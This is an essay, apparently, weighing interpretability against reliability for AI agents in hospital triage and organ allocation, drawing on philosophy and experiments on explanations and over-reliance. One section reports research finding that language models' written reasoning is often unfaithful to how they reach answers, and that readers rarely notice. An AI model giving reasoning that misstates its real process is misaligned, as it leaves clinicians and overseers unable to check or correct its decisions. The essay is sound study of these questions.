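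*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2019) developed computational reliabilism, a version of reliabilism for computer simulations. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) extended it to medicine. Durán and Jongsma use the example of "dose-AI", a black box that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that medical staff are justified in believing a dose is right if dose-AI is reliable, even if none of them can follow the calculation. The evidence for its reliability includes comparisons with known solutions and real data, tests of whether results depend on a quirk of the model, the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert judgment.

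Reliabilism says that a belief can be justified even if the believer has no proof that the process that produced it is reliable. That may be enough for a bird-watcher, but a hospital that buys dose-AI has to be able to show evidence that the system is reliable. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes this point about anyone responsible for a computer system, because an error could have serious moral and legal consequences.

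Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't do what their supporters want. If a second program explains a black box, perhaps with a coloured map of the parts of a mole that led to a skin cancer diagnosis, people need a reason to believe the second program. It may be just as opaque as the black box, and a third program to explain it would have the same problem.

People can test an explanation without a further explanation, so this regress is less damaging than it looks. If the map indicates that the mole's edge mattered most, a researcher can blur the edge and see whether the diagnosis changes. But reliabilists recommend this kind of evidence, so anyone who gives this reply concedes that people must test explanations too before trusting them.

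Vijayaraghavan and Badea accept part of the case against their own premise, citing Krishnan's *Against interpretability* (2020) for the point that interpretability isn't necessarily useful by itself but becomes useful when it serves a specific goal. If a hospital's goal is to catch errors, it should compare interpretability with other ways of catching them, such as trials, spot checks and audits. Whether interpretability works better than these may depend on the type of error.

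### A classifier with an excellent score

Reliabilists don't think a good record alone is enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to sort ID photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal", using more than 1,850 photos, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a measure of how well it separated the two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was genuine.

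Durán argues that this network's output does not justify believing that a person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, but the network used only faces. Computational reliabilism therefore calls for three kinds of evidence: technical performance, a sound basis in the relevant science, and scrutiny by other people through debate and replication. The network's technical performance was very good, but its scientific basis was poor.

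Durán also claims that transparency would not have helped, since tracing how the network used eyes and mouths would only show where its score came from. This is less convincing, because an explanation showing that the network was responding to shirt collars would have given Wu and Zhang an excellent reason to doubt their result. Durán grants in a footnote that a supporter of explanations could argue this way.

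The example also makes reliabilism seem more dependent on interpretability than its supporters suggest. To judge whether a classifier has a sound scientific basis, people have to know at least what information it uses and what its categories mean. Durán and Jongsma even wrote in 2021 that transparency is necessary, though not sufficient, to establish that a black box is reliable. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, pointed out that this is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliabilism doesn't require transparency.

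In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma again called their theory a genuine alternative to transparency, but added that physicians must at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. A supporter of interpretability could accept much of that, so the remaining disagreement is mainly about whether anyone needs to see inside the algorithm.

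### When conditions change

Cynthia Rudin would avoid the regress by doing without the second program. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argues for models that people can understand directly and calls it a myth that these are necessarily less accurate. For example, a clinician can check by hand a score that adds points for six measurements. If such a score predicts as well as a black box, the hospital loses no accuracy by using it, and the charge of "lethal prejudice" fails.

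Her argument is weaker for an agent that has to read free text and request missing tests, because no short formula can do that. A hospital could still use a language model to extract the facts from the record and a readable formula to turn them into a recommendation. Clinicians could then check the formula completely, but not the extraction.

Understanding an algorithm is most useful when conditions change. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges how serious a patient's cancer is. A toxic factory has raised the risk of severe cancer in one postal area, so when a scan is unclear, the algorithm correctly assumes the worst about patients who live there. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk has gone, but the algorithm still assumes the worst, so some patients have unnecessary surgery. Nobody notices, because doctors can't tell whether a tumour they have removed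 would have been harmless.

A doctor who knew that the algorithm used the postal area could have raised the problem when the factory closed, while one who had only the algorithm's track record would have seen years of success. Véliz and colleagues think that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment, but few hospitals would run a new trial after every local change. They also question the comparison with aspirin, because aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data.

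Reliabilists can reply that they never claimed a reliable system would be reliable everywhere. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology as only locally reliable. He credits it with success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local clinicians' best diagnosis. Agreement with clinicians doesn't prove that an output is right, but the contrast is a warning. Smart and colleagues give the example of dragonflies, which find water by the polarised light it reflects. This works well until they meet a pool of oil, which polarises light even more strongly and traps them. Smart and colleagues advise continuing to check that a model still fits the people it serves.

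Such monitoring works if errors show up in the data. It would probably detect a rise in missed heart attacks, but not the unnecessary cancer surgery. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote takes the similarly practical view that opacity is a problem insofar as it makes a model less likely to work in new settings or worsens the decisions clinicians and machines make together.

Understanding how a model works can prevent harm before any outcome data exist. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model trained on pneumonia records rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ratings to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in great danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate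 model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma on the rating.

Critics answer that the model correctly predicted who dies under the usual care, which was the question its data could answer. They say the mistake would be using it to answer a different question, and that a proper test of that use would reveal this. They are right, but the test would involve sending asthmatic patients home with pneumonia, whereas someone who can read the model can find the problem without risking anyone's life.

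### Values hidden in a recommendation

Changing conditions can make a factual prediction unreliable. Moral decisions have a further problem, because the agent's output may already contain a value judgment. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a doctor who receive a recommendation for a course of chemotherapy from a black box. The patient and doctor can't tell whether the recommendation is based on the view that a longer life is worth more pain, and the patient may disagree with that view.

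Durán and Jongsma accept that a reliable output doesn't settle what to do. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has an increased risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would wait for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Doctors who believe the same prediction can still disagree about treatment, so somebody has to deliberate about which to choose.

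Their solution is for the algorithm to rank suitable treatments instead of giving a single answer, and for either the algorithm or the doctor to add the risks and side effects. The doctor and patient can then apply their own values without knowing how the algorithm works.

This is good advice when an agent can separate facts from values. In the kidney example, it could forecast how many years each patient would gain and leave the doctors to weigh those years against the older patient's four extra years of waiting. The forecasts could come from a black box with a good record. But if the agent ranks the patients, its ranking can hide a value judgment, such as that years of life matter most. Once the agent weighs the years gained against the wait, the doctors need to know its weights, because no record of correct answers can show that those weights are right.

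Knowing the weights is a fairly limited form of interpretability, because the doctors don't have to follow every calculation behind the forecasts. If the hospital sets the weights itself and tests that the agent follows them, the doctors may not need to look inside the agent at all.

### Reasons owed to patients

A patient who doesn't get the kidney can reasonably ask whether the hospital considered their long wait and why it counted for less. Saying that the agent recommended the other patient and is usually right doesn't answer that. A similar answer might be acceptable for a blood test, where "right" has a clear meaning.

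The doctor can sometimes answer without understanding the agent. If she examined both cases and decided that the younger patient's extra years outweighed the wait, those are her reasons, and the agent's calculations don't matter. Durán and Jongsma point out that doctors are already responsible for using MRI scanners whose workings they can't fully explain. They think a doctor should be able to explain what a proposed treatment would mean for the patient, which is different from explaining the algorithm.

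But if she accepted the recommendation because she had no time to compare the cases, she has no such reasons of her own. An explanation added to a black box might give her some. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify decisions they make with AI.

The justification may be false. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports an argument by Babic and colleagues that such an explanation comes from a simpler function that imitates the black box, which still makes the decision. If the explanation mentions years of life but the agent responded to the postal area, the doctor will sincerely tell the patient something untrue. She could avoid this by treating the explanation as a suggestion and asking whether it would justify the choice even if the agent had never existed. Her own judgment would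 then justify the decision.

The duty to give reasons is therefore a strong argument for having reasons for a decision, but it is only sometimes an argument for knowing the agent's reasons. That second argument is clearest when the agent decides alone or when the clinician's approval is a formality.

### Explanations have error rates too

Interpretability also depends on reliability, because an explanation is of little use if the agent or the explanation itself is unreliable.

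Suppose an agent reads the same record five times and recommends "urgent" three times and "can wait" twice. An explanation of one "urgent" answer may be accurate and mention the patient's fast pulse. But the pulse was just as fast when the agent recommended waiting, so the clinician can't use the explanation to predict what the agent will do with the next patient who has a fast pulse. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva found.

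Vijayaraghavan and Badea list three difficulties with explanations raised by the philosopher David Watson. It may be unclear what an explanation is about, for example whether it describes the agent's output or the real-world process that produced the data. Explanations also have their own rates of error and inconsistency, and they can change over time. Vijayaraghavan and Badea therefore recommend testing explanations in different situations and checking whether they stay consistent.

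A simple model shows how much the error rate can matter. Suppose an accurate explanation always lets the clinician see whether the agent's label is right. An inaccurate one is unrelated to the label and looks faulty half the time. The clinician overrides the agent whenever the explanation looks faulty. Let e be the agent's error rate and u the share of explanations that are inaccurate. The team makes a mistake when an inaccurate explanation looks sound but the agent is wrong, or looks faulty but the agent is right.

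Team error rate = e × u/2 + (1 − e) × u/2 = u/2

The agent's own error rate cancels out, so if 20% of the explanations are inaccurate, the team errs in 10% of cases whichever agent the hospital buys.

| Agent's error rate | Errors per 1,000 patients, agent alone | Errors per 1,000 patients, with explanations that are 20% inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 100 |
| 10% | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 20 | 100 |

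The explanations help a lot with the worst agent, make no difference with the middle one and do serious harm with the best. Using them is better than relying on the agent alone only if u is less than 2e, so an agent that errs in 2% of cases needs explanations that are inaccurate less than 4% of the time. Real clinicians also look at the patient and wouldn't override a label because of a strange explanation alone, so the harm would probably be smaller. But the better the agent is, the more accurate its explanations must be to justify overruling it.

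### A silent adviser and a lucid one

Reliability is different from understanding. An adviser could be never wrong but give no reasons, while another could explain itself with complete clarity and honesty but give the right recommendation only 60% of the time.

For triage labels that the hospital can later check, the adviser that gives no explanations is clearly better. A clinician who always follows it will never mislabel a patient, so explanations could not make the labels more accurate.

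A clinician who always followed the lucid adviser would mislabel 400 of 1,000 patients. Its reasons are useful only if she can tell good ones from bad ones. Suppose she judges them correctly 90% of the time, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. She then accepts 540 of the 600 right recommendations and rejects 360 of the 400 wrong ones. Because there are only two labels, rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the patient the correct label, so she gets 900 right in total. She would also get 900 right if the adviser were right half the time or 95% of the time, so the team's reliability depends entirely on her judgment. The clinician in the running example gets 880 right without help, so the adviser's clear reasons help her label only 20 more patients correctly.

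The silent adviser looks less attractive for allocating the donor kidney. Suppose there is a morally correct choice and the adviser always makes it. The hospital would then allocate every kidney correctly, but it could tell the patients who missed out only that the adviser is never wrong. Someone who thinks only outcomes matter may accept this, but someone who thinks patients are entitled to reasons will think the hospital still owes them an explanation.

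The example also assumes that the hospital knows the adviser is flawless. In practice, the hospital would have only a record of the adviser's past choices, and for kidneys it couldn't say which of those were correct. An adviser that was always right might look the same from outside as one with a consistent prejudice nobody had thought to test for, but the lucid adviser would at least reveal any prejudice it had.

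### What interpretability is a precondition for

If "precondition" means that no team can be reliable without interpretability, the silent adviser and the laboratory machine are both counterexamples, and the laboratory machine example doesn't assume perfection. Vijayaraghavan and Badea don't make so strong a claim. They conclude that people can build trustworthy moral agents without any transparency, at least for narrow and well-defined tasks, but that it is then much harder to assess those agents rigorously.

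Their conclusion supports a practical sense of the word. In the examples of the closed factory, the patients with asthma and the hidden weights, a record looks good or can't exist, and someone who knew what the algorithm relied on could have found the problem. People may therefore need some interpretability in such cases to show that a team is reliable, or to keep it reliable as conditions change. How much they need depends on what other checks they have. A hospital that learns the outcome of every case within a week needs less than one that never learns it, which is why the practical argument is strongest for morally loaded decisions.

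The duty to give reasons supports treating interpretability as a moral precondition. This precondition concerns whether the hospital treats a patient properly, so it would hold even for a team that never made a mistake. A hospital should write it as a separate requirement, because a team can meet any reliability target and still be unable to tell a patient why they didn't get the kidney.

Because explanations depend on reliability, a hospital should check whether an agent gives the same recommendation when it sees the same case twice, and how often its explanations are wrong, before asking clinicians to act on those explanations.

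## What explanations add, and how much interpretability to ask for

Researchers test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors by giving people its advice with and without explanations and counting how often they accept correct and incorrect advice. In many of these experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

### Explanations that increase agreement

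*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that earlier studies reporting a benefit from explanations had used an AI much more accurate than the people it advised. In such studies, anything that makes people agree with the AI raises their score, even an explanation that merely sounds good.

The researchers therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people completed each version of each task. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the usual explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI. For the logic questions, one of the researchers wrote a short argument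 for the AI's answer. Participants learned the right answer after each question and earned more if they were accurate.

On the beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, so these teams achieved complementarity. People who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But on both the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show.

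For the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less.

When a researcher instead of the software chose which passages to highlight as explanations, accuracy did not improve significantly, although more participants found the explanations useful (53% compared with 38% on the beer reviews).

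### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide, often unconsciously, whether checking an answer is worth the effort. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many people will skip the check. They will probably check more if the explanation saves them a lot of work or if they have more to lose from a mistake.

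Five experiments tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to that exit, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In the first experiment, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which are very tedious to solve, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw only the suggested exit. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but were harder to follow and didn't reduce over-reliance. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents reduced over-reliance.

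In an exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion. Only 15 people saw this version, so the result doesn't show that such a display would eliminate over-reliance in general.

A simple calculation shows how an explanation can save work. Let c be the time a check takes, e the agent's error rate and q the share of its errors that the check reveals:

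Time spent per error caught = c / (e × q)

In the earlier example of an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, the clinician spends 30 minutes for each error she catches if she fully checks every label, at three minutes per label. If an explanation lets her check each label in 20 seconds and catch 60% of the errors, she spends less than six minutes per error caught. If she catches only 6% of the errors with the same 20-second check, she spends about 56 minutes per error caught and misses the other 94%.

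This account explains why explanations helped with large mazes but not with logic questions. It is easy to see that a path crosses a wall, but judging an argument for an answer takes much the same reasoning as answering the question. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) concludes more generally that explanations are useful only insofar as they let people verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy.

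Triage includes both kinds of task. If the agent labels a patient "urgent" because of an abnormal ECG and displays the tracing, a clinician can check that finding in seconds. Wrongly labeling a patient "can wait" is the more dangerous mistake, and that label is also harder to verify. The clinician has to be sure that nothing in the record suggests danger, and a note listing normal results doesn't show what the agent overlooked.

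The same problem arises with longer tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) explains that a reviewer of a coding agent's work has to reconstruct what the code should do and run the tests, which takes far longer than clicking "approve". Nearly all the oversight experiments it draws on predate agents that work on long tasks. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies of a computer-using agent, reviewers also had to deal with assumptions built into the agent's work, and their own criteria for a correct answer were subjective and changed as they worked.

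### Experiments with language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how these explanations affect reliance in a preregistered experiment. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with access to prepared responses from a fictional model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Clickable sources also increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so.

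The result for sources fits the explanation based on the effort of checking, since a link can make a factual claim quick to check. But in the earlier study of 46 physicians, a supporting citation also made them accept more wrong advice. Readers who don't open a citation can still treat it as a sign of authority, so a hospital that adds citations should find out whether its clinicians read them.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, offers stronger evidence for showing people material they can check. Online workers judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the workers' majority vote. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict.

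On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers then compared ten ways for the AI to assist the workers. Showing workers the AI's explanation, confidence and verdict led them to over-rely on it. Showing them only search results and quoted evidence did not, and it raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

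The benefit may not last. As the workers gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping, and help that pushed them towards an answer became harmful. A hospital would therefore have to repeat any such test after its clinicians had used the agent for a while.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a study in which high school graduates judged an AI's answers to Indian engineering entrance exam problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, either with no explanation or with one of four kinds.

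| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only seeing arguments for and against an answer helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. People who saw the full reasoning accepted wrong answers no more often than people who saw only the answer, and they accepted more of the right ones. They judged 60.4% of all answers correctly, the same share as people who saw both sides. With 25 people in each group, each percentage for wrong answers is based on about 100 judgments, so a seven-point gap could easily be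 due to chance. Presenting both sides is promising but needs a larger trial.

The best evidence from medicine is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from brief descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

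Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% CI 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the diagnosis alone. This comparison doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' claim that the gain came from radiologists being better able to spot the model's errors.

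Part of the gain may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted for this difference, but the advantage was no longer significant when they looked only at cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

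The list of five diagnoses was the worst at preventing errors, as radiologists followed its top suggestion 80% of the time when both the suggestion and its justification were wrong. Offering alternatives is not enough to make people question the AI's advice. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so even the best explanation didn't produce complementarity.

### Written reasoning and the model's actual process

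An explanation is faithful if it describes how the model reached its answer, even if the reasoning was bad. A sound argument for a correct answer is still unfaithful if the model reached that answer another way. Kim and colleagues note that the reasons a language model gives usually support its answer but don't necessarily reflect how it reached that answer.

Several lines of research suggest that written reasoning is an unreliable guide to that process. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which models' answers did not always follow from their written reasoning, and others in which the correctness of the reasoning was only loosely related to that of the answer. Models could reach correct answers after writing steps that made no sense to a reader. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report in *Position* that Barez and colleagues found in 2025 that such reasoning was "frequently unfaithful".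 Users of the leading commercial models usually see only a summary of the reasoning, which can introduce further inaccuracies.

People are poor at noticing when an explanation is unfaithful to how the AI reached its answer. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited by Palod's team, found that users rated responses with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as those with faithful ones when they saw them on their own. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answers already existed, but people still rated 83% of these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the records of the AI's own reasoning.

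A hospital can test some explanations by changing the record. Suppose the triage agent labels a man "urgent" and mentions only his fast pulse. If the label changes when the hospital removes an old letter from a cardiology clinic, the letter mattered and the explanation omitted it. If the label doesn't change, similar letters may still matter for other patients. A few such tests can therefore expose an unfaithful explanation, but they can't prove that explanations are generally faithful.

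The faithfulness of an explanation matters less when the clinician can check the answer itself. An abnormal ECG is a good reason to treat a patient urgently, even if the agent based its answer on something else. Faithfulness matters more when the agent helps decide who gets the last free bed, because an explanation that cites medical need could hide a preference for patients with articulate relatives.

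A clinician may also be least critical of a model's explanation when she already agrees with its verdict. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with a model's verdict, and those who agreed more also noticed fewer errors in its reasoning. A clinician who already favours giving a bed to the younger of two patients may therefore approve a bad argument for doing so.

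### Four levels of interpretability

Vijayaraghavan and Badea treat interpretability as a matter of degree and ask for the minimum each kind of moral agent needs. They order four levels roughly by how hard it is to build an agent that meets each one. The triage examples are illustrations.

| Level | What people have | An example in triage |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | Inputs and outputs only | The patient's record and the label |
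| Explanation after the fact | A separate account of an opaque model's output | A note that the patient's pulse probably mattered most |
| Algorithmic transparency | A formal understanding of how the algorithm learns, or of limits on what it will do | A proof that very low blood pressure always leads to "urgent" |
| Decomposability | An intuitive, step-by-step explanation of each major decision | The points added for each vital sign, and the total |

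For a single-purpose agent, they require at least a guarantee about its behaviour, which may be a logical rule or a limit on how often something can happen. A general-purpose agent also needs to explain its steps as it works on each task. For a system of many agents, they recommend setting limits on each agent and combining these into limits on the whole system. They also recommend tailoring explanations to the user, since a developer fixing an agent and a nurse using it need to know different things.

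The triage agent has one narrow job, so it would need a guarantee about its behavior but not an explanation of every label. The hospital could put the language model inside ordinary software that labels anyone with dangerously low blood pressure "urgent", whatever the model recommends. The model would remain a black box, but everyone would know that the agent could never label such a patient non-urgent. If the hospital later let the agent also order tests, prescribe drugs and allocate beds, the agent would be closer to a general-purpose one and would have to explain its steps on each of those jobs.

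Limits on individual agents don't always make the whole system safe. Suppose three departments each have an agent that may send up to four patients an hour to a scanner that can handle eight. Together they can send 12 without any agent exceeding its limit. Vijayaraghavan and Badea avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agents cooperate and don't affect each other unpredictably. A hospital can't assume this, so it would need to limit total referrals and test all the agents together.

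Vijayaraghavan and Badea describe the 2023 scheme as general safety rules based on limited evidence, and they expect the rules to change. The paper is also inconsistent about what it requires. One part says that a trustworthy black box must, at minimum, have explanations or sequences of decisions that are consistent across important groups of patients. The conclusion says that every single-purpose agent needs a guarantee about its behaviour. A triage agent with consistent explanations but no guarantee would meet only the first standard. Requiring the guarantee is safer, because an agent can give consistent explanations and still send a patient in shock to the waiting room.

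More recent evidence also makes it less clear how to classify language models. Vijayaraghavan and Badea saw written step-by-step reasoning as a promising route to decomposability. But if the text doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, even a detailed account is closer to an after-the-fact explanation. A hospital should therefore not accept an agent's written reasoning as evidence that the agent meets the highest level.

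Another weakness is that the minimum depends only on how many jobs an agent has, while the need for interpretability also depends on the kind of decision. An agent that only chooses who gets the last bed has a single purpose, so a behavioural guarantee would meet the minimum. Yet, as with the donor kidney, people most need to know the agent's weights for this kind of decision. A more sensible minimum would be a guarantee for labels the hospital can later check, and a guarantee plus disclosed and tested weights for choices between patients.

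### What people say they want

Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should learn to build AI that reasons as its users would with enough time and information. In an online pilot survey, they asked 150 Americans to choose between three imaginary systems, assuming all three were equally accurate. One couldn't accurately explain how it reached its decisions. The other two could, but one reasoned in an unfamiliar way and the other reasoned like "a thoughtful, informed person".

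A statistically significant majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. People were least likely to prefer one system over the other for tasks such as forecasting the weather and scheduling meetings. When asked in more detail about kidney allocation and self-driving cars, most participants called accuracy essential. More than a quarter also said it was essential that the AI decide as they would, and about another quarter called this very desirable.

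The wording probably helped the human-like system, which was described as reasoning like a thoughtful, informed person, while the alternative could "feel unfamiliar or foreign". A fairer test would show people actual explanations of both kinds without describing one more favourably than the other.

A more serious objection is that people may prefer explanations that don't improve their decisions. Bansal and colleagues' participants found the researcher-chosen highlights more useful but were no more accurate with them. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated the one-sided arguments most helpful but accepted more wrong answers with them than with any other kind of explanation. Keswani and colleagues' participants made no decisions with the three systems, so the survey can't show which one would have helped them most.

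Human-like reasoning might even make a team less reliable. An agent that reasons like a clinician may overlook the same unusual heart attacks the clinician does, while one that uses an unfamiliar method might catch some of them. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that different reasoning can have this advantage.

They agree that accuracy is one of the most important criteria, but their main claim is that some people will refuse to let an AI act for them if its reasoning seems foreign. If so, a well-tested agent could go unused. The survey is only modest evidence for this, because people who say they prefer one system may still be willing to use another.

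The objection is also weaker for moral decisions. It is unclear what "equally accurate" means when competent people disagree about who should get a kidney, so participants may have cared about the reasoning because they had no other way to judge the choice. Their preference is a reason for a hospital to ask patients which reasons they would accept for losing a place in the queue, and to consider their answers when setting the agent's weights. It doesn't prove that the human-like system would choose better.

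## How much reliability to require, and how to show it

How reliable a triage team has to be depends on how much harm its mistakes cause and how much it costs to prevent them. A hospital can start by working out when a clinician's review is worth paying for.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose a wrong label costs 10,000 on average, in any currency, and a clinician's review of one label costs 20. As in the earlier example, the clinician catches 60% of the agent's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct labels. If e is the agent's error rate, review pays when the errors it removes are worth more than the review itself plus the errors it adds:

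10,000 × 0.6e > 20 + 10,000 × 0.05(1 − e)

The two sides are equal at e = 0.08, so review lowers the average cost per patient if the agent errs in more than 8% of cases. For the agent that errs in 10%, review cuts this cost from 1,000 to 870. For an agent that errs in 2%, review would raise the cost from 200 to 590, even if the clinician still caught 60% of the errors.

With k for the cost of a review, C for the cost of an error, d for the share of errors the clinician catches and f for the share of correct labels wrongly overridden, the threshold is:

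e = (k/C + f) / (d + f)

Nearly all of the 8% threshold comes from the clinician overriding correct labels. If that never happened, the threshold would fall to 0.33%. Making reviews free would lower it only to 7.7%. Raising the cost of each error to 1,000,000 would also lower it only to 7.7%, because the clinician's own mistakes would become more expensive too.

The result changes greatly if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose the agent's errors still cost 10,000, but a wrong override usually just moves someone with a minor injury up the queue, at a cost of 500. Review is then worthwhile whenever the agent errs in more than about 0.75% of cases. A hospital that uses one average cost for both kinds of mistake could therefore abolish a review that is well worth keeping.

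The threshold only determines whether to review. To judge whether the final decisions are good enough, the hospital has to decide how much expected harm per patient it will accept and divide that by the harm an error causes. The result is the highest error rate it can allow. If it accepts an expected harm of 100 per patient and an error causes a harm of 10,000, at most 1% of final labels can be wrong. If an error caused a harm of 100,000, the limit would be 0.1%. The team in the running example mislabels 8.5% of patients, which exceeds both limits.

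### What the calculation leaves out

At these prices, skipping 500 reviews saves as much as one wrong label costs. That may be a fair exchange if the error means a longer wait for a sprained ankle. But if it means a death, the savings can't undo it, and many people would refuse the exchange however much it saved. A hospital can assign death a very high cost, but it may prefer a separate limit on irreversible harm that savings elsewhere can't offset.

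The people who save money when reviews are skipped are also usually not the people harmed by the errors. The hospital avoids the cost of a review, but it is the patient whose heart attack may go untreated. An average error rate can hide who bears this harm. Suppose the agent mislabels 45 of 900 patients who speak the local language and 30 of 100 who don't. Its overall error rate is 7.5%, which is below the calculated threshold for review, but the rate for the second group is 30%, far above it. Skipping review would look efficient on average, but those patients would bear the most harm per person.

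Rights are even harder to fit into a comparison of costs and benefits. A defendant keeps the right to a hearing even if hearings cost more than the mistakes they prevent. A hospital may not sort patients by race even if doing so would slightly reduce its error rate. Such rules limit which options the hospital may compare.

### Agents that act alone

Suppose the hospital allows at most 2% of final labels to be wrong. An agent that acts alone must err in no more than 2% of cases. If a clinician reviews its labels, catches 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides only 0.5% of its correct labels, the agent can err in up to 3.8% of cases and the team will still meet the limit. An agent acting alone can also repeat one mistake on patient after patient before anyone notices, which is another reason to require higher reliability from it.

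Aviation regulators apply the same principle to software tools. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without this check, the tool should meet a standard that matches the risk.

Few clinicians' reviews would count as full and independent verification. A review isn't independent if the clinician sees the agent's label before examining the patient, and it isn't full if the clinician has time to check only every third record.

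The looser limit for a reviewed agent is therefore safe only if somebody has measured how well the review works. If the clinician catches 30% of the errors instead of 60%, the agent that errs in 3.8% of cases leaves 3.1% of final labels wrong, well above the limit. If she overrides 5% of correct labels, as in the running example, no agent can meet the limit, because she would change 5% of even a perfect agent's labels to wrong ones.

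A small trial measures clinicians' catch rate only roughly. If they catch 24 of 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 74%. A cautious hospital would use the lower figure, which reduces the agent's permitted error rate from 3.8% to about 2.8%.

### Numerical targets in safety engineering

Engineers in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil, work out how reliable a protective system must be from the accidents it has to prevent. Suppose a tank would overflow dangerously once in 10 years without protection, and the company will tolerate one overflow in 10,000 years. The automatic shut-off must then fail at most 1 in 1,000 times it is needed.

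The international standard IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that have to act only occasionally, the levels are:

| Level | Probability of a dangerous failure each time the system has to act |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | From 1 in 100 to just under 1 in 10 |
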